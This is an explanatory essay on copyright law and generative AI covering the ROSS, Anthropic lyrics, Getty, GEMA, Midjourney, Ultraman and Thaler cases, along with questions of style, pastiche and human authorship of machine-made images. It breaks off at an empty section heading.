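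To teach the program what a good answer looks like, ROSS hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The trial judge found that 2,243 of the questions were so close to the headnotes, and so unlike the opinions, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

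On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the ruling against ROSS. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court found that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright protection and that ROSS had used them for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's. ROSS's advertisements compared the two services, and some law firms had switched.

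ROSS's best argument was that it used the headnotes only internally, to train a program, and never showed them to customers. The court regarded the training as an intermediate step towards a rival research service. That gave the use a slightly different purpose, but the court called it "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

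The decision is unfavorable to image models if the purpose of the finished product matters, because a developer copies illustrations to build something that supplies illustrations, and training is a step toward that product. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. In a brief to Stein, the Alliance argues that AI training has no transformative purpose and that the defendants are wrong to rely on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

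Defendants can answer that ROSS's system was not generative and only returned existing passages, as the court expressly noted. ROSS also replaced one product with another of the same kind, while an image model can do jobs that no single illustrator in its training data did. However, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* says that lawyers expect other litigants to test how far the court's reasoning goes.

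Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) faults the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea, because an accurate one-sentence statement of a legal rule leaves a writer little choice. The court reasoned that the editors chose which point to cover, which facts to include and how to phrase them. A painter has far more choices, so this criticism would not help an image developer much.

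Older cases about software help developers more. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the federal appeals court in California allowed a company to copy Sega's code to learn how to make games for Sega's console. The games competed with Sega's, but the company had copied the code to get at functional details that copyright doesn't protect. An image developer can argue that training similarly extracts unprotected things, such as how shadows fall or what a heron looks like. Artists reply that it also extracts their expression, because that is part of what makes the outputs good. The Third Circuit's decision binds federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands, and most of the large AI cases are in California and New York.

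### Mash-ups of song lyrics

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, the training and the outputs are both in dispute. The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued in October 2023, and the case covers 499 works. In January 2025 the court approved an agreement that Anthropic would maintain "guardrails" to keep Claude from reproducing lyrics, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit*.

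Judge Eumi Lee has struggled with the question of who copies. In March 2025 she dismissed a claim that Anthropic had contributed to infringement by its users, because the publishers alleged only that unnamed users "might" ask for lyrics. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that the publishers also seemed to concede that they or their investigators had typed at least some of the prompts in their examples. Lee later let important parts of the case proceed. Anthropic now argues that users, not the company, cause any outputs containing lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

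Anthropic also says that it had no particular need for these lyrics, which were a tiny part of what Claude learned from. The publishers treat this as an admission, arguing that if Anthropic didn't need the lyrics, it had no justification for copying them, and that Claude's outputs show its real reason for doing so (PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) summarises the filing). The same argument would apply to almost any image model, since a developer with 2.3 billion pictures could do without any one of them. Developers would rather justify copying the collection as a whole. No appeals court has said whether the justification must cover each work or only the collection.

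Lee held a daylong hearing on 21 October 2026 and seemed open to the fair-use defence for training. She also said that "mash-up" lyrics from Claude might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. That comment was about outputs, and it presupposes some copying. It fits poorly with the Warhol decision, since a mash-up used as song lyrics has the same purpose as the songs it came from. But her remark was not a ruling, and she may have been trying out an idea.

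At another hearing on 30 October she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). The categories matter because the fair-use answer could differ for a word-for-word chorus, a blend of two songs and a new song in a familiar style. On 4 November a judge dismissed the publishers' claims over more than 20,000 other songs but let them try again (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). There had been no ruling on fair use by then.

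### Is the model itself a copy?

Under the U.S. Copyright Act, an object can be a copy of a work if a person can perceive or reproduce the work from it with the help of a machine, which is why a disc containing a film is a copy. Artists argue that a trained model is a copy in the same sense, since the right prompt can make it reproduce a training picture. They also argue that the model is a derivative work because it is based on their pictures.

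The argument that a model is itself a derivative work has done poorly. In 2023, at an earlier stage of the Meta case, Judge Chhabria called it "nonsensical" to describe Llama as a recasting or adaptation of anyone's book. A file of numerical settings doesn't resemble a novel or a painting, so it is hard to show substantial similarity in the ordinary way.

The claim that the model contains copies has lasted longer. In January 2023, the illustrator Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt (*Andersen v. Stability AI*). Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the first complaint, partly because the artists conceded that no output was likely to closely match a particular training picture. The artists then amended it, citing among other things a boast by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into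 a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. In August 2024 Orrick allowed the claim that the model itself contains infringing copies to go forward. He had to assume the artists' allegations were true, so he didn't decide whether they were.

The boast can't be literally right, because two gigabytes spread over 2.3 billion pictures is less than one byte each, and a byte holds a single letter of plain text. But the settings aren't divided equally among the pictures. A model could keep a few in some detail, particularly ones that appear many times in the training data, and almost nothing specific about the rest. Experiments have to show how often this happens. Whether the model is a copy may therefore have a different answer for each picture.

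ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment trial gets pushed back in Concord Music v. Anthropic* (2026) listed the *Andersen* summary judgment hearing, where Orrick could rule without a trial, for 4 November 2026. It also warned that most of these cases had already been delayed at least once, and the hearing may not take place until February 2027.

Two European courts have ruled on whether a model is a copy, and they disagreed. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London for using its pictures to train Stable Diffusion. During the 2025 trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no good evidence that the training had happened in Britain. It also dropped its claim about outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts in question. This left Getty arguing that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country.

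Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's argument that Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing article in November 2025. She accepted that something intangible, such as a downloadable model, could be an infringing article, but only if it contained a copy. On the evidence before her, Stable Diffusion did not store the photographs and never had. Getty won only a narrow trade-mark claim about its watermarks appearing in outputs. In December, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point.

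A week after the London judgment, a regional court in Munich reached the opposite conclusion about language models. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT produced largely intact in answer to simple requests. The court concluded that the lyrics were present in the models, even if only as numerical probabilities. Germany's exception for analysing text and data didn't apply, because keeping the lyrics goes beyond analysing them. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs, because the users had contributed very little to them. The judgment was open to appeal.

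The conflict is smaller than it looks. Smith had expert evidence about how a diffusion model works and no surviving claim about a particular output, while the Munich judges had nine texts that the model could plainly produce. A court could follow both and hold that a model is a copy only of the works it can reproduce. It would then matter which works those are. This would also be difficult for developers who release their models, because they can't easily remove one picture from a model that millions of people have already downloaded.

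### Lawful training, unlawful picture

Suppose a court follows reasoning like that in *Bartz* and decides that Stability's training was transformative because the company copied billions of pictures to build a general tool, not to supply those pictures to anyone. A user then asks for an old lighthouse keeper at dusk, gets a near-copy of the photographer's portrait and sells it to a travel magazine. The court's reasoning doesn't excuse this copy, which serves the same purpose as the photograph, takes nearly all of it and costs the photographer a sale. The film studios' case against Midjourney is largely about outputs like this.

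A developer can also be liable when its outputs are lawful. ROSS lost although its system gave users only passages from judicial opinions, which anyone may copy. No infringing outputs were at issue in *Bartz*, but Anthropic still had to pay for its pirated library. Under market dilution, a developer could even lose because its outputs are so good and so plentiful, though none of them is a copy. And if a critic uses an unlawfully trained model to parody the lighthouse portrait, the parody can still be fair use, because the critic's purpose is different from the developer's.

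Outputs still matter as evidence about training. Alsup relied on the absence of infringing outputs, and the music publishers use lyrics that Claude produced to argue about why Anthropic copied the songs. In the newspapers' case, OpenAI says its expert found only 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That rate, about one in 830,000, is good evidence that people rarely use ChatGPT to read newspaper articles for free. But the count comes from OpenAI's own expert, leaves out close paraphrases, and reflects only what users happened to ask for. A model could contain many articles that nobody in those chats tried to extract.

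## How have courts judged the pictures these models make?

In the two rulings on books, the developers benefited because nobody had shown the judge an output that copied the authors' text. The film studios suing Midjourney, by contrast, have included many outputs in their court papers. Disney and Universal sued in Los Angeles in June 2025, and Warner Bros. filed a similar case that September. Judge John Kronstadt approved combining the two cases in November, according to PacerMonitor's docket for *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc*. By mid-October 2026 he had not ruled on whether any of the pictures infringes.

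### Yoda on request

Midjourney charges subscribers between $10 and $120 a month, and the cheapest plan provides roughly 200 pictures. In Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), the studios set its outputs beside pictures of their own characters. Many of the prompts named a character and little else. Others named a film or a studio, and some named nothing that anyone owns. Leaving out the technical settings, they included these:

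| Prompt | What Midjourney produced |
|---|---|
| "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" | Yoda |
| "Pixar" | Sulley, from *Monsters, Inc.* |
| "Superhero fight scene" | Spider-Man |
| "animated toys" | Characters from *Toy Story* |
| "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls" | The Minions |
| "screencap" | Spider-Man, Loki, and Elsa from *Frozen* |

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, and Reid Southen, a film artist, typed the last three prompts for an article they published in January 2024, and the studios reprinted the results. Unlike someone who types "Yoda", someone who types "animated toys" might be happy with any toys. Warner Bros. alleges the same about the prompt "classic comic book superhero battle", according to *Scooby-Doo and the Case of Stolen IP*, a law-school article on its suit.

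Most of these pictures don't seem to be copies of particular film frames. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Accuses Disney of Trying 'Have It Both Ways' with AI* reproduces the Yoda comparison, in which Midjourney's Yoda holds a blue lightsaber, while his lightsaber in the film stills is green. Marcus and Southen also got pictures that the studios describe as copies of stills from *Avengers: Infinity War*, but the studios' case doesn't depend on those.

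Midjourney also runs a public gallery called Explore, where a search for "Iron Man" brings up pictures of Iron Man that other subscribers generated, along with the prompts they used. Disney and Universal argue that this advertises infringement. They add that Midjourney already blocks prompts for violence and nudity, so it could block prompts for their characters. Before suing, they sent Midjourney letters asking it to do so. Midjourney told Disney in December 2024 that it was reviewing the letter, didn't reply to Universal, and released a new version of its model in April 2025.

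### "Synthesized from scratch"

In its answer, filed that August, Midjourney (2025) argues that training is fair use, citing the rulings on books. It says a model learns much as a person learns to draw, by absorbing patterns instead of memorising individual works. It also says the model responds to a prompt with a new picture "synthesized from scratch" instead of retrieving a stored one.

That may describe the process accurately, but the result could still infringe. A painter who knows *Star Wars* well can paint Darth Vader on a blank canvas without looking at a film still, and the painting will be new but will also copy the character. Copyright covers copying from memory, so how the model assembled the picture matters much less than whether the protected expression in it came from the studios' films.

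Midjourney's better argument is that it can't know whether a picture infringes unless a copyright owner complains and it learns how the user means to use the picture. People may want a picture of Homer Simpson for non-commercial fan art, trying out ideas, or criticism and social commentary. In Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), the lawyer Randall McCarthy adds that an output may be only a draft that the user goes on to change. "It's never been the law that you're guilty of infringement before you're done painting," he said.

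McCarthy is right that courts usually compare finished works, but the right of reproduction doesn't depend on publication, and Midjourney delivers a complete, downloadable picture for money. Some users' fair uses would not necessarily excuse the company's own copying, since it sells the same service to critics and to people who want a Yoda poster without buying one. Robert Rosenberg, another lawyer quoted there, contrasted Midjourney with YouTube, which only hosts what other people made, and said that "Midjourney created the work."

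Midjourney also told the studios that they should have used its takedown procedure, in which an owner identifies a particular picture and its web address and the company removes it. American law protects websites that follow such a procedure from liability for what their users post. The lawyers Bloomberg Government interviewed disagreed on whether that protection covers a company whose program makes the picture.

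### The prompts that did not work

Lawyers preparing a complaint like this can try as many prompts as they like and keep only the pictures that help their case. Midjourney therefore asked for every prompt that the studios or their agents had tried, along with the outputs. It also asked for documents about the studios' own use of generative AI.

Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin, who handles evidence disputes in the case, ruled on both requests on 15 June 2026. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (Tushnet, 2026) analyses the order. Midjourney had argued that if Disney builds or uses similar models, it is conceding that they produce something new and useful, which would support the claim that Midjourney's use is transformative. Richlin disagreed because the first fair-use factor concerns the defendant's use. He cited the Supreme Court's remark in the Warhol case that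 the same copying may be fair for one purpose and not for another. Tushnet, a copyright scholar, objects that a studio training the same kind of model would be a different user with the same purpose.

Richlin did think the studios' use of AI might have some bearing on market harm and industry custom. He ordered them to hand over documents about AI pictures and videos made for consumers that feature the characters in the case, but not about internal tools. Two weeks later, Midjourney asked Judge Kronstadt to review the order. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) quotes the company as saying that if the studios train on other people's work, this is "powerful evidence that the relevant industry considers such conduct to be fair use". Midjourney also pleads "unclean hands", a defence against plaintiffs who have behaved badly over the same matter. Courts rarely accept it, and hypocrisy by the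 studios wouldn't change what Midjourney copied. Evidence that the studios train this way might be more useful for showing how much unlicensed training people in the business regard as normal.

The studios agreed to disclose the prompts behind the pictures in their complaint and the other outputs generated alongside those pictures. Richlin let them withhold the rest, because the choice of prompts reveals their lawyers' thinking about the case, and the law protects such preparatory work very strongly. Midjourney argued that the studios had given up this protection by typing the prompts into its service, whose terms make prompts public by default. Richlin rejected that argument, but noted that Midjourney is free to search its own records for what the lawyers typed.

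The missing prompts don't affect whether a particular picture infringes. A picture that copies Spider-Man does so whether it was the first attempt or the thousandth. But the prompts matter a great deal to a judgement about the model. Suppose the complaint shows four pictures of Disney heroes, all made with prompts like "Superhero fight scene" that name no character. If the lawyers tried five such prompts, most people who ask Midjourney for a generic superhero will get one of Disney's. If they tried 500, the model usually draws something else, and the complaint has picked out its rare failures.

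A judge who follows Alsup's reasoning about training would want to know how often the model produces infringing pictures. That rate also bears on how much business the studios lose and whether any filters work. Tushnet worries that the ruling makes it harder to ask how difficult it was to get an infringing picture out of the model. She suggests that a defendant could first offer evidence that it had tried to prevent such outputs, and the plaintiff would then have to show that the precautions failed.

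Richlin thought the unused prompts mattered little compared with the tens of millions of subscriber prompts connected with the studios' works. The two sides were finalising a method for sampling those statistically. Suppose there are 30 million, the parties draw 10,000 at random, and 7,000 of the resulting pictures show a protected character. They could then estimate that about 21 million of all the pictures do, give or take 300,000. That would be far better evidence of what subscribers get than pictures made from lawyers' prompts. But if the parties find the prompts by searching for characters' names, the sample will leave out prompts like "animated toys", so it couldn't measure how often the model produces a character the user didn't ask for.

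The studios will also see Midjourney's training data. On 29 September 2026 Richlin approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to copy all the image and video data it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model, and its video model, to storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that the data will include captions, and that a named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. The studios' experts can then count how many times Yoda appears and look for the source of a particular output. Artists who sue a human illustrator almost never get such a complete record of what the illustrator has seen.

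### Who is the copier?

If Midjourney makes the pictures, it infringes directly, and the studios don't have to prove knowledge or intent. If its subscribers make them, the studios need a theory of secondary liability, which holds one party responsible for another's infringement. The studios pleaded secondary liability as a fallback. It can be contributory, for knowingly helping or encouraging the infringement, or vicarious, for profiting directly from infringement that the defendant had the right and ability to control.

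Two older Supreme Court decisions shaped the law on contributory infringement. In 1984 the Court refused to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders, because they had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it held that Grokster, a file-sharing company, could be liable because it had promoted its software as a way to copy films and music. In September 2025 Disney and other studios sued the Chinese company MiniMax over a video generator it had marketed as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket". That slogan may make MiniMax's case more like Grokster's than Sony's.

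The Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability further in March 2026, when it ruled for the broadband provider Cox in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. A jury had ordered Cox to pay the record companies $1 billion over customers who shared music illegally, partly because Cox kept serving customers it knew were infringing. The Court held that a service provider is a contributory infringer only if it intends people to use its service for infringement. A plaintiff can show this by proving that the company either encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing isn't enough. Techdirt's *With Cox V. Sony The Supreme Court Provides Yet Another Internet-Protecting Decision* (2026) welcomed the result.

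AI companies began citing *Cox* almost at once. In the New York cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, Judge Stein refused in August 2026 to let two newspapers add new theories of contributory liability against Microsoft (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies news plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026). In July, Midjourney had asked Kronstadt to dismiss the contributory claim against it, arguing that there is no evidence it encouraged users to produce copyrighted material (Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case*, 2026). The studios replied that *Cox* still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). The motion was still pending in mid-October.

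The studios can argue that Midjourney encourages infringement by running a gallery where anyone can search for Iron Man and copy the prompt. They can also argue that Midjourney tailored its service to infringement by training it on their films. A claim against the chip company NVIDIA survived *Cox* on a ground similar to the second. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains that NVIDIA had allegedly given its customers small programs to fetch and prepare a data collection containing pirated books. The judge focused on those programs rather than on NVIDIA's broader toolkit, which has many lawful uses. Midjourney can reply that its model is like the toolkit because it can produce many kinds of images.

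Even if Midjourney wins the motion, the claims for direct and vicarious infringement would remain, because the motion concerns only contributory liability. The direct claim is also easier to make against an image company than against a broadband company, because Cox carried files that its customers already had, while Midjourney's computers produce the picture. Midjourney says that its service works only at the direction of users. That plausibly describes a user who types "Yoda with lightsaber", but not one who types "screencap" and gets Elsa.

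### Why characters are easy to infringe

Copyright in a film can extend to its characters. Learned Hand wrote in 1930 that the less developed a character is, the less an author can claim it. Anyone may use the idea of a jealous husband or a wise old teacher, but a character with enough particular detail is expression. The federal appeals court in California, whose rulings bind Kronstadt, set out the modern test in *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), which held that copyright protected the Batmobile against a man who built and sold replicas of it. Under that test, a character is protected if it has physical as well as conceptual qualities, is recognisable as the same character whenever it appears, and is especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression.

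The studios wrote their complaint with this test in mind. For many franchises, they say the characters have "expressive conceptual and physical qualities" that make them distinctive and immediately recognisable. They then list features such as Vader's black robes, mask and helmet, or the Minions' yellow capsule bodies, metal goggles and denim overalls.

Copyright protects a character more broadly than it protects a single picture. If a photographer's copyright covers one view of a lighthouse keeper, another artist can avoid infringing it by choosing a different pose, angle and light. Such changes don't avoid infringement with Yoda, because the owner's right covers him from any angle, in any setting, with a lightsaber of any colour. A new picture of him can therefore be absent from the training data, and perhaps show an unprecedented scene, and still infringe because it copies the same protected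 design.

Image models are also unusually good at drawing famous characters. The internet has huge numbers of pictures of Spider-Man, made by thousands of people, and nearly all show the same red and blue suit and have his name in the caption. A model that learns to draw Spider-Man from these pictures learns the protected features, because the pictures have those features in common. It may have only a dozen pictures of an obscure illustrator's heron to learn from.

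The studios' weakest examples are probably the ones where the prompt describes the character. In one, Marcus and Southen asked for a "man in robes with light sword" and got Luke Skywalker. A man in robes with a glowing sword is arguably just an idea, so Disney would have to point to something more, such as Luke's particular face, hair and costume. Copyright in a character can also expire in stages. The earliest Mickey Mouse, from 1928, entered the American public domain in 2024, so anyone may draw that version, but not the distinctive features of later versions still under copyright.

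### Book covers that were not similar enough

A freelance artist sued the publisher Hachette, claiming that it had used AI to make derivative works of his art for the covers of Sandra Brown's novels. A federal judge in New York dismissed his claims in July 2026 because he had not shown substantial similarity between his pictures and the covers, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. The "for now" in the headline suggests that he may get another chance.

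The artist's case failed because he didn't show that the covers contained protected expression from his art, the point on which the studios' case is strongest. He had to show this even if a program had learned from his art or started from it. Hundreds of thriller covers show a lone figure on a dark road under a stormy sky, and anyone may use those elements. If that's all the two pictures share, it doesn't matter whether the cover came from an image model, a photo library or a designer who admired the artist's work.

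The rule seems right, though it has a drawback. Someone designing a cover might upload an artist's painting to an image model and keep asking for changes until the likeness falls below the threshold. The final cover would not infringe under the reasoning in the Hachette case. The copy made by uploading the painting might, but the artist would have to learn of it, and the published cover wouldn't reveal it.

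### Style

Artists complain about imitation of their style at least as often as about copies of their pictures. A user can add a living illustrator's name to a prompt and, in seconds, get a picture that the illustrator's clients might mistake for hers. The usual legal answer is that copyright doesn't protect style, because a style is a way of making many pictures, and a right over it would let the first Impressionist stop all the others from painting that way.

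Benjamin Sobel, a legal scholar, argues in *Elements of Style* (2024) that American courts sometimes protect style even when they say they don't. They often judge similarity by the overall impression that two pictures make, which depends on line, colour and mood as well as subject. The best-known example is *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987). Saul Steinberg had drawn a famous *New Yorker* cover showing the world as a Manhattan resident sees it, with a few detailed city blocks and then a river and a nearly empty continent. Columbia's poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* used a similar view, facing east, with a few Russian landmarks beyond the ocean. The judge ruled for Steinberg without a trial, noting that "style is one ingredient of 'expression'".

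Columbia's artist took much more than a manner of drawing. The poster also had a similar layout, similar buildings and similar spiky lettering, and the judge found the similarity in all of these details together. The case therefore supports Sobel's claim that style counts towards infringement, but gives little support to a claim over style alone. If a user asks for a picture of Lisbon harbour in the style of Steinberg and the model draws the harbour in thin, whimsical ink lines, the result is probably lawful. If the model puts a few detailed streets in front, then a band of river and a tiny schematic world beyond, the picture may be too close to Steinberg's magazine cover, even though the user never mentioned it. A model that has learned an artist's style from a small number of pictures may have trouble separating that style from the pictures' composition.

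The U.S. Copyright Office considered whether to protect artistic style in 2024, in the first part of its report on copyright and AI. It took artists' worries seriously but recommended against a new right over style, partly because other laws, such as those on unfair competition, may help in some cases. In the later part on training, it said that imitations of a creator's style can still harm the creator's market, which is relevant to whether the training was fair use. If judges accept this theory, known as market dilution, imitating a style that nobody can own might still count against a developer, which would protect style indirectly.

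The artists in *Andersen* also sued Midjourney under trademark law, for falsely implying that the artists endorsed its product and for imitating the distinctive look of their work. IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) reports that Judge Orrick let the false-endorsement claim go forward because he could decide only later, on the evidence, whether buyers were likely to be confused. Because such a claim requires confusion about who made or approved something, it doesn't help an illustrator whose clients knowingly use a cheaper machine instead.

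The biggest public argument about style came in March 2025, when OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Within days people had filled social media with family photographs, film scenes and news pictures redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio that Hayao Miyazaki co-founded. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used one as his profile picture. The company said it refused requests for the style of individual living artists but allowed "broader studio styles". That distinction is weak here because Miyazaki is alive and the studio's look is largely his.

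Most of those pictures probably took nothing that Ghibli owns. Soft greens, big painted clouds and simple round faces are features of a style, and a family on a beach is the family's own subject. A picture that added Totoro, the studio's large grey forest spirit, would probably take something Ghibli owns, since he is as distinctive a character as Yoda. When somebody turned a well-known press photograph into a Ghibli scene, the photographer may have had the best claim, because the redrawing kept the photograph's composition. After the Warhol decision, a new look on its own wouldn't make such a picture transformative.

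Ghibli didn't sue over the trend, but in October 2025 a Japanese trade association it belongs to asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' works without permission. Focusing on training was sensible because training involves copying actual frames of the films, whatever the outputs look like.

### Ultraman in China

China's copyright statute lists permitted uses and has no general defence for transformative ones, though Chinese courts have sometimes borrowed from the American fair-use factors. Its courts were among the first to rule on the outputs of image models, in two cases about Ultraman, a giant silver-and-red hero from Japanese television. The company that held the Chinese rights brought both cases.

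The Guangzhou Internet Court decided the first case in February 2024. The defendant ran a website with a drawing feature that relied on a third party's model. When the rights holder asked for Ultraman, the feature generated pictures of the character. The court found that these pictures were substantially similar to the original and that the website had infringed the right of reproduction. Other prompts had asked for Ultraman with long hair, or merged with the heroine of another series. The court held that the resulting pictures kept protected features while adding new ones, and that they infringed the separate right of adaptation because the website had no licence. An American court might also have considered whether the additions gave the pictures a further purpose.

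The court ordered the website to stop infringing and to block ordinary prompts that would produce Ultraman. It refused to order the deletion of training data because the defendant hadn't trained the model. Damages were only 10,000 yuan, roughly $1,400. The judges faulted the website for failing to warn users, label its pictures as machine-made or offer a way to complain, but they didn't want to burden a young industry too heavily.

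In the second case, in Hangzhou, subscribers had uploaded pictures of Ultraman to a platform, used them to train small add-on models, and shared those models so that other people could generate images of him too. The court held that the platform had helped its users infringe, because the character was famous, the platform profited, and it should have known what its users were doing. An appeals court upheld the ruling at the end of 2024, with damages of 30,000 yuan. The Hangzhou judges were more lenient about the copying involved in training than about outputs, and the American book cases reached roughly the same position by different reasoning. The two countries now differ widely on secondary liability, though, because the Hangzhou court required only that the platform should have known about the infringement, while in the United States even actual knowledge isn't enough after *Cox*.

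### Pastiche in Europe

European Union law also lets its member states make a copyright exception for "caricature, parody or pastiche". Pastiche usually means an open imitation of another artist's manner, so it's the closest thing in European law to a defence for people who make pictures in someone else's style.

In the leading case, the producer Moses Pelham took a two-second rhythm from a 1977 recording by the German group Kraftwerk and looped it under a rap song in 1997. Kraftwerk sued, and German courts have been hearing the dispute ever since. Germany added a pastiche exception to its statute in 2021, and its highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what "pastiche" means (case C-590/23). The word could have covered any artistic engagement with an earlier work, which would have made the exception a broad defence rather like *Cariou*.

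The Court of Justice chose a narrower meaning of pastiche in April 2026, rejecting its use as a catch-all. A pastiche must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and must use some of the work's characteristic features to engage in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with it. The dialogue can be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or something humorous or critical. Nobody has to prove the maker's intent if someone who knows the earlier work can recognise the pastiche.

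That last point suits image models, since courts need not look for an intention behind a picture that no one fully intended. It may also be more generous than American law after Warhol, because a tribute qualifies without criticizing the original. But the dialogue has to be visible in the picture. If a user puts the Minions around the table of Leonardo's *Last Supper*, a viewer could see a joke about both the painting and the films. A Minion standing in a field evokes *Despicable Me* without any dialogue with it, and most of the prompts in the studios' complaint produced pictures closer to this.

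## Can an image be original in law if a machine made it?

A generated picture can avoid copying any character, photograph or composition and still have no copyright protection. United States copyright law recognizes only human authors, so nobody gains the right to stop others from copying a picture made entirely by a machine. Anyone may print it on merchandise, including competitors of the company that paid for it.

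The lack of an owner doesn't protect the picture from infringement claims, so the illustrator could still sue over the heron conducting teapots.

### A machine named as the author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, generated by a program he had built and called the Creativity Machine. He listed the machine as the sole author and himself only as the owner. The U.S. Copyright Office refused, and Thaler sued its head, Shira Perlmutter. After Judge Howell upheld the refusal in 2023, he appealed.

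Judge Patricia Millett wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion rejecting Thaler's appeal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). She relied on the text of the Copyright Act, which makes most copyrights last for the author's life plus seventy years, lets an author's widow, widower and children exercise certain rights, and requires applicants to state the author's nationality. She reasoned that these provisions make sense only if authors are people. Other appeals courts had already rejected copyright claims over a monkey's photographs of itself and an artist's wildflower garden.

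The D.C. Circuit's ruling is narrow. The court didn't decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author. Thaler had waived his fallback argument, that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, before the Copyright Office, so the court didn't consider it. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* argues that the rule will therefore have little practical effect, and quotes Millett's remark that it "does not impede the protection of works made with artificial intelligence". On this view, applicants need only name themselves instead of the program. But the Copyright Office also asks what the named person did.

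On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's case, Bomboy reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). Thaler had asked whether copyright can cover a system's output when no natural person made a "direct, traditional authorial contribution". The refusal leaves the appeal ruling in place but doesn't decide that question, and the Court could still take it up in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

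### Why prompts are not enough

Most people who use an image model do more than Thaler said he did, because they type a prompt and often revise it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concluded that, with the systems then generally available, prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors.

The Office reasoned from cases about people who hire others to make things. In one, a woman told programmers what tasks a program should perform, but she wasn't an author of the program because she wrote no code. In another, a man asked a printer to rescale and combine a set of maps. He was the author because he had directed the work in specific detail and the printer hadn't changed the substance of his expression. So a person can be the author of a work that someone else carries out, but only if the one carrying it out has little left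 to decide.

To show how much a prompt leaves open, the Copyright Office gave Google's Gemini a prompt of just under fifty words, asking for a photograph of a cat in a robe and spectacles, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The image showed such a cat but left out the highly detailed wood that the prompt had also requested. The prompt had not specified the cat's breed, pose or expression, or asked for the human hand that was holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a much different cat.

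The Copyright Office compared revising a prompt many times to "re-rolling" dice, because the user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them. The labour of revising doesn't count towards copyright either, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist* that copyright rewards originality, not effort. Some commenters compared prompting to Jackson Pollock's drip painting, since Pollock couldn't control where every drop landed. The Office answered that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the placement of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own body.

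Midjourney users can get nearly the same picture each time by setting a seed, a number that fixes the random noise from which the model starts. The Copyright Office thought that control mattered rather than predictability. I think this is right, because a user can get the same picture twice without having chosen its details.

The Office said it might reach a different conclusion if later systems gave users more control. It also agreed that a sufficiently creative prompt can be copyrighted as writing, so a user may own the rights to a prompt but not to the resulting image.

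### 624 prompts

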